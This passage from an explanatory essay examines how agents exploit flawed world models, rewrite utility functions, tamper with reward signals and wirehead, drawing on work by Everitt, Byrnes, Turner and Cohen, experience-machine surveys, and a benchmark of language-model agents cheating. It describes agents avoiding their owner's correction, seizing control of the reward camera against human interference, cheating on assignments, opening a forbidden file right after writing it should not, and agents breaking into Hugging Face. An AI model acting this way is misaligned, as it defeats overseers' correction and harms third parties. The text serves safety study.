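Even if the utility refers to the right variable and the model is accurate about both pumping and taping, the model may be wrong about other actions. Suppose the agent has 100 other actions, such as knocking on the side of the tank, that take almost no effort and do nothing to the water. If each one has an independent 1% chance that the model wrongly forecasts a full tank, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

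An agent that picked one of these actions at random would hit an error only 1% of the time. A planner compares all of them and chooses the one with the best forecast, so if an error makes knocking on the tank look like the best way to get water, the planner will knock on the tank.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a learned model to plan a route through a maze. The model wrongly allows the agent to pass through a wall, so the agent plans a three-step route when the real one takes seven steps.

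*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem by comparing the values of two policies, π and π′, under two models. The models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) but J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

Here J₁ could be a policy's value in the real world and J₂ its value according to the agent's model. The paper proves that such a pair of policies exists for any imperfect model if the agent can freely adjust its action probabilities, even within a small range. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases where every policy has the same value.

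The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form the pair. If no such change exists, the two values always rise and fall together, so the models rank all policies in the same order. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not rule out such a pair, because its policy can still change slightly within that set.

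This result counts even the smallest disagreement, so it does not show that the agent's chosen plan will be much worse than it looks. A second theorem limits how large the disagreements can be. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the greatest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes. Let ε be the disagreement a designer is willing to accept when rewards lie between 0 and 1. No two policies exist for which each model prefers a different one by more than ε, provided that the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

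H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is 1, the most reward available in a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent has an effective horizon of 10 steps, so its model can have an error of up to about 1.2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the limit falls to about 0.01%. Both theorems cover only fully observable worlds with a finite number of states, so they do not apply directly to an agent that has to infer the water level.

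The usual defence is to penalise plans that pass through situations where the model is uncertain. This makes the agent safer but keeps it close to what it already knows, so the tank agent might never try a better pump.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model instead. They show a person two predicted events and ask which is more realistic, focusing on cases where several versions of the model disagree. They ask about realism rather than success because a person judging success might prefer the shortcut through the wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%.

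The comparisons in these tests came from a program that knew the true rules of the maze. The researchers measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. The method also suits errors that people can easily see. Anyone can reject a prediction that an agent will walk through a wall, but the owner of the tank would have more trouble judging a prediction about water behind a taped gauge.

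### Changing the function that scores the plans

An agent with an accurate model could still change its utility function and leave the tank empty. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

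If the tank agent could do the same for a penalty of 0.05, its choice would depend on which utility function it used to score the result.

| Function used to score the plan | Pump | Rewrite the function |
|---|---|---|
| The one the agent will have afterwards | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| The one it has now | 0.60 | −0.05 |

In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues call an agent *hedonistic* if it scores the future with the utility functions it will have then. If it loses nothing by rewriting those functions, this agent can give itself a utility of 1 at every future step, which no other plan can beat. An agent that scores the future with its present function sees that, after such a rewrite, its later self would have no reason to pump and the tank would stay empty. They prove that this second kind of agent makes only harmless changes to itself, provided it correctly forecasts how those changes will affect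 its later actions.

This rule protects the function but not its inputs, so the chess agent could still alter the chessboard program to make itself appear to be winning.

### The cost of keeping the present function

An agent that judges everything by its current reward function may also defend that function's mistakes. Everitt and colleagues show this in their later work on reward tampering, using another version of their grid with rocks and diamonds. The owner wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function favours rocks by mistake at first. The owner will correct the function if the agent visits, and the agent can also change the function itself.

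A standard reinforcement learner changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that scores plans by its present reward function and anticipates the owner's correction avoids the owner and collects rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the owner, so it ends up collecting diamonds. It may waste effort, though, because it could spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them after the correction.

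The 2016 paper describes two further problems for an agent that anticipates changes to itself. If its designers want its utility function to improve as it learns about their values, the agent may prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects. It could then be stuck with a wrong model of the world.

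Designers could instead have the agent pursue whatever its owner really wants and treat corrections as evidence about that. In the example with rocks and diamonds, this agent goes to the owner as soon as possible to find out what to collect. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent might interrogate its owner by force to get information. It might also ignore a genuine correction if its assumptions about how people give corrections are wrong. They suggest also having the agent plan as though its way of learning from corrections will never change. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing that learning process if it went wrong.

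## Whether reward training teaches an agent to value the world or the signal

Hibbard and Everitt analyse agents that score plans with a function their designers chose. Most trained agents have no such function written into them. Instead, designers supply a reward, a learning rule adjusts the parts of the agent that led to the reward, and the agent may come to value something nobody specified.

Suppose the tank's owner again checks the water every evening and rewards the agent by pressing a button. After a year, the agent reliably keeps the tank full. It may want water in the tank or the reward that follows. As long as it can't get one without the other, it will behave the same either way. Researchers disagree about which to expect, largely because they make different assumptions about how the agent explores, plans and learns.

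### Credit for what the agent had in mind

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a planning agent usually wants something other than its reward signal. The agent he describes learns to model the world and predict reward. It cannot query its reward function about imagined events, so it chooses plans based on what it has come to find desirable.

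A separate and much simpler procedure edits those desires. When a reward is larger than the agent expected, the procedure makes whichever concepts are active in the agent's model more desirable. It uses no information about what those concepts mean or what caused the reward, so whether the agent comes to desire water or the button more depends on which it was thinking about.

If most of the credit goes to whatever was active just before the reward, the reward signal gets little because it arrives too late. The order in which the agent learns things also matters, because credit assignment stops once the agent predicts its rewards correctly. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". It resembles blocking in animals, where an expected reward prevents learning about a new cue.

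A simple version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent's expected reward is the sum of the desirability of its active concepts, and each active concept gains a tenth of the prediction error. After 40 rewarded evenings of the agent thinking only of water, water has a desirability of 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.985. If the agent then learns about the reward signal and thinks of both, the two concepts split the remaining 0.015 equally, and the signal ends up at about 0.007. If the agent had known about both from the start, each would have ended up at about 0.5.

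The agent can now send itself the reward, at a penalty of 0.05. The tank is empty, and pumping still works 80% of the time, at a penalty of 0.2.

| Action | Learned about water first | Learned about both together |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Send itself the reward | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| Do both | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The agent that learned about water first only pumps, while the other also sends itself the reward. This second agent has what Byrnes calls a weak wireheading drive, meaning it wants more reward, other things being equal. An agent with a strong drive would care about nothing else. Byrnes suspects that almost all people have only the weak drive.

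He also suspects that learning may favour concepts that are simple functions of the senses over abstract ones. Such a bias could lead the tank agent to value the gauge reading rather than the water. The agent might then want to tape over the gauge even if it had no interest in its reward signal.

Byrnes does not recommend building agents this way. The editing procedure follows rules of thumb and can produce conflicting desires, so the agent may find the same plan attractive or unattractive depending on how it thinks about it. Designers would struggle to check what the agent had come to want. An agent that came to want water would also have a reason to sabotage the procedure, since further editing might make it want something else.

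### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that this process doesn't require the agent to want reward. When the tank agent notices a low level, starts the pump and later gets a reward, training makes it more likely to start the pump at low levels. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent already had such thoughts and acted on them.

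Suppose the agent later discovers that it could press the owner's button itself. It can foresee that pressing would make it more inclined to press again, and that it would eventually stop filling the tank. Because it currently wants water, it leaves the button alone. An agent that scores the future by its present utility function reasons the same way. Turner adds that ordinary training might produce such an agent without anyone designing it to reason like this.

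One objection is that training selects whichever behaviour earns the most reward, and so should select agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the owner rewards the agent only when the tank is full, selection for reward is also selection for full tanks. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people mainly want other things.

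Some algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. These proofs generally assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Such a learner would at some point press the button, and the resulting reward would teach it to press again. Turner answers that real agents cannot explore so thoroughly, because many of the things they would have to try would destroy them. He accepts that an agent that pressed the button early by chance might learn to keep pressing it, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

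Turner made the argument mainly about algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world. He expects similar conclusions for many planning agents, but not for AIXI, which seeks reward by definition. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. It asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms do.

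### Two explanations of the same rewards

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect advanced agents to take control of the reward signal. Their agent learns its goal from its observations. When people send it a large reward because they are satisfied with something, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

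Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a box that always accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Every reward so far fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera reads.

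The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will reject the hypothesis about the box. The best plan under the remaining hypothesis is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

The agent will run the test if four of Cohen's assumptions hold. It must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, taking the value of information into account. It must not start out almost certain that reward follows the world, and it must lose little by running the test. The result is catastrophic if two more assumptions hold: the agent's actions must give it some way to take over, and it must be capable enough to beat people who try to stop it.

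The tank agent shows how the starting probabilities and the length of the future interact. Suppose the tank drains every night, so pumping is worth 0.6 a day. Let p be the probability that reward follows the signal and not the water. If it does, the agent can earn 0.95 a day by sending itself the signal, a gain of 0.35. If it doesn't, a day spent trying this is worth −0.05, a loss of 0.65. With n days left, the test is worthwhile when

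0.35 × n × p > 0.65 × (1 − p)

The agent needs two days if p is 50%, 184 days if p is 1%, and about 5,000 years if p is one in a million. An agent that cares only about today should run the test only if p is above 65%.

Cohen gives chess as a case where p would be tiny, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes a planet with a computer on it that checks who won. But an agent that works in the wider world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the hypothesis about the signal adds little complexity. He also accepts that an agent with a short enough horizon should not behave this way. He has designed a pessimistic agent that violates the planning assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible hypothesis predicts, so it avoids actions nobody has tried.

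An interviewer asked whether designers could put false numbers in front of the camera during training and tell the agent to ignore them. Cohen replied that telling it would require another signal, such as a button that marks a reward as invalid. The agent could then hypothesize that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make this hypothesis too unlikely for the agent to test, and he would like others to investigate.

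### Does the agent already know what it wants?

Suppose the tank agent sends itself a reward while the tank is empty. If it already wants water, it learns how the reward line works but has no reason to stop wanting water. But if it treats reward as evidence about its goal, it learns that its goal never required water. Much of the disagreement between Turner and Cohen is about which kind of agent training produces.

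Planning therefore helps Turner's agent foresee and avoid a change in its own desires, whereas it lets Cohen's agent design the experiment that leads it to tamper. Exploration matters in both arguments, but Turner worries that an agent will discover tampering by accident early in training, while Cohen expects a capable agent to look for it deliberately.

In the interview, Cohen argues that capable agents will have to keep learning what their goal is. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what counts as success in each one, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal. Whatever it observes is part of the physical world, and the agent can interfere with it. The same would be true of a chatbot that learned what to do from hearing its user say "perfect, that's great". Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more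 reward than any person could unless it was trying to earn reward.

He thinks the comparison with evolution is weak because evolution is slow and learns only from lives people actually live. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. An artificial learner with a model of the world could practise in imagined situations and correct a goal that stopped earning reward in them.

Cohen's argument is most convincing for an agent that keeps receiving reward while it works and uses that reward to decide what to do next. It applies less clearly to an agent that has finished training and no longer receives reward. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some contexts. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what developers will build, and it doesn't show that every reward-trained agent looks to the reward signal for its goal.

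### The experience machine

People also learn from reward, and philosophers have long asked whether people care about the world or only about their experience of it. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they wanted. They would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick asked whether people should plug in for life. He expected most to refuse, and philosophers have widely taken such refusal as evidence that people value more than how their lives feel from the inside.

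Nozick's experience machine resembles a delusion box, since it replaces a person's evidence about the world. Refusing to enter it would suggest that the person values states of the world and not just observations.

Most people refuse to enter the machine when they hear the story as Nozick told it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year students given this version preferred reality. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) reversed the question by telling students that they were already in a machine and asking if they wanted to leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) tested a version in which both lives were equally happy, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) varied what would happen to family and friends.

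| Study | People asked | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | 79 students | Nozick's version | 16% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already connected; real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already connected; real life is as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | About 80 students | Choosing for a stranger who has spent half his life in each | 55% |
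| Rowland | 81 people online | Choosing for a stranger; both lives equally happy | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 people in the US | Choosing for oneself; the machine is more enjoyable | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 people in the US | The same, but family and friends have entered their own machines | 68% |

De Brigard attributes the reversal to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Someone who cares only about pleasant experiences but dislikes big changes might refuse to enter the machine, and might also refuse to leave it. The refusal that Nozick expected is therefore weak evidence that people value reality. A later chapter, De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a possible reason.

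But in the reversed version, as Rowland points out, the machine is the status quo, so the same bias makes people more likely to choose it. Leaving would also mean losing everyone they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13% when De Brigard reversed the question, but this figure is from the prison version only. Half the students chose reality when it meant being rich in Monaco.

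Status quo bias also explains only part of the difference of about 40 percentage points between the two 2013 results in the table. Weijers later broke that difference into steps. Removing distractions from the story raised the share of people choosing the machine by 16 points, having them choose for a stranger added 12, and having the stranger already divide his life between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last step changes the status quo, although choosing for someone else may also weaken the bias.

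According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in the 2013 study gave reasons that ignored the thought experiment's conditions, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Others mentioned their responsibilities to people outside. In the 2018 results, the share choosing the machine rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends had already gone, which suggests that relationships matter a great deal.

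In the study where both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people said the stranger should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the result badly undermined because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more important limit is that choosing reality meant giving up no happiness, so even someone who valued reality very slightly would choose it.

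Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and contact with reality, but give pleasure more weight. This fits the difference between the answers in the prison and Monaco cases, and it looks much like the weak drive Byrnes describes. But the surveys don't measure the brain's reward signal, and Byrnes warns that feelings of pleasure have a complicated relationship with it.

Another experiment replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hindriks and Douven found 29% in favour of the machine and 53% in favour of the pill. Taking the pill is closer to stimulating dopamine neurons than to deceiving the senses. Some people who would refuse false experiences may accept pleasure they haven't earned, though the pill may also be more popular because it is more familiar than a tank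 with electrodes.

### Turning down a drug

Hibbard offers his own motives as evidence that valuing the world protects against wireheading. He says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that, as an addict, he would stop valuing his health and his wife. He values both now, so he counts addiction as a bad outcome.

People often decline drugs for reasons like this, judging a change in their desires by the desires they have now. But a person who cared only about pleasure might also decline, because addiction can bring years of misery. To separate the two motives, the drug would have to be pleasant for life and harmless to the user. The pill comes closer to that, and about half of the people asked favoured it.

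Addiction also shows that foresight doesn't always protect people. Many know what a drug does and take it anyway, and some first get it from a doctor or try it before they understand the risk. The drug can then change what they want, whether or not they would have approved of the change.

The same thing can happen to the tank agent. The agent that learned about water first gives the reward signal a desirability of only 0.007, so it doesn't send itself a reward. Suppose a fault sends it three rewards of 1 while the tank is empty and it has only the signal in mind. The signal's desirability rises to 0.11, then 0.20, then 0.28. Sending itself the reward as well as pumping now adds 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.055, which is slightly more than the penalty of 0.05. The agent will start doing both, although it would have rejected this change in advance.

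Hibbard's reasoning can keep an agent from choosing the first dose if the agent knows what the dose would do and its plans control its actions. It doesn't protect an agent that gets the dose by accident or one whose habits can override its plans.

### What language-model agents do

Language models learn to predict huge amounts of text before developers train them with reward, so the models have already read about rewards, tests and graders when reward training begins. A model may therefore be thinking about its reward from the start, which weakens the protection that comes from learning about the world first. Turner has acknowledged that he overlooked this in his original argument, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary reward training won't make reward an agent's main goal.

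Current agents often break the rules to do well on a task. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents assignments in ten categories, from mathematics to creative writing. In most of them, the researchers made clear that they expected independent work, but left an opportunity to cheat. Averaged over the categories, the agents' scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

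A more serious case happened outside the benchmark, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Phan and colleagues report that OpenAI was evaluating the agents with reduced safeguards. The agents compromised research infrastructure before breaching Hugging Face, and OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

The agents may have wanted to find out how they were being scored, which is roughly what Cohen would expect of an agent looking for the source of its reward. But an agent might also want to know the scoring rules because it wants to do what its developers asked and isn't sure what that is, as a student might ask for a marking scheme. Or reward training may have strengthened a habit of looking for the grader without giving the agent any further goal. Breaking into another company's systems is harmful under any of these explanations, but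 the break-in alone does not show which explanation is right.

Cheating on an assignment also differs from corrupting a signal. In one CheatBench task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, and reading the recorded coordinates counts as cheating. An agent that cared only about the photograph's real location might still read them, because they give the true answer more reliably than guessing does. It would break the rules about how to find the answer without tampering with the reward or the evidence that the reward depends on.

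The scores also depend heavily on the situation. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of episodes that involved preparing documents for clients and 2% of those with board games. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 100% for tedious calculations and 0% for a drawing competition. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task to ask agents to show their ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs. Telling agents not to cheat often helped but didn't reliably stop them. It is hard to explain such large differences by a single fixed desire for reward in each agent without also knowing what the agent thought the task allowed and how hard it found honest work.

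A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous. Phan and colleagues caution that it shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. An agent that wanted reward above all else would behave well too if it expected to get caught, although in their tests agents that voiced suspicion of being tested did not cheat less.

Agents' stated reasons don't settle the matter either. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 was assigned to design a protein and came across the location of a colleague's work. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, then opened it in its next action. An agent that writes about getting a high reward may want the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, or it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

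A better test would separate reward from task completion, which normally go together in training. Turner proposes offering agents a choice between more reward with the task unfinished and a finished task with no extra reward. He would count an agent as a reward-seeker if it chose the reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task and also tried to influence the reward signal. The agent would have to come from ordinary training, without instructions to seek reward or examples of doing so.
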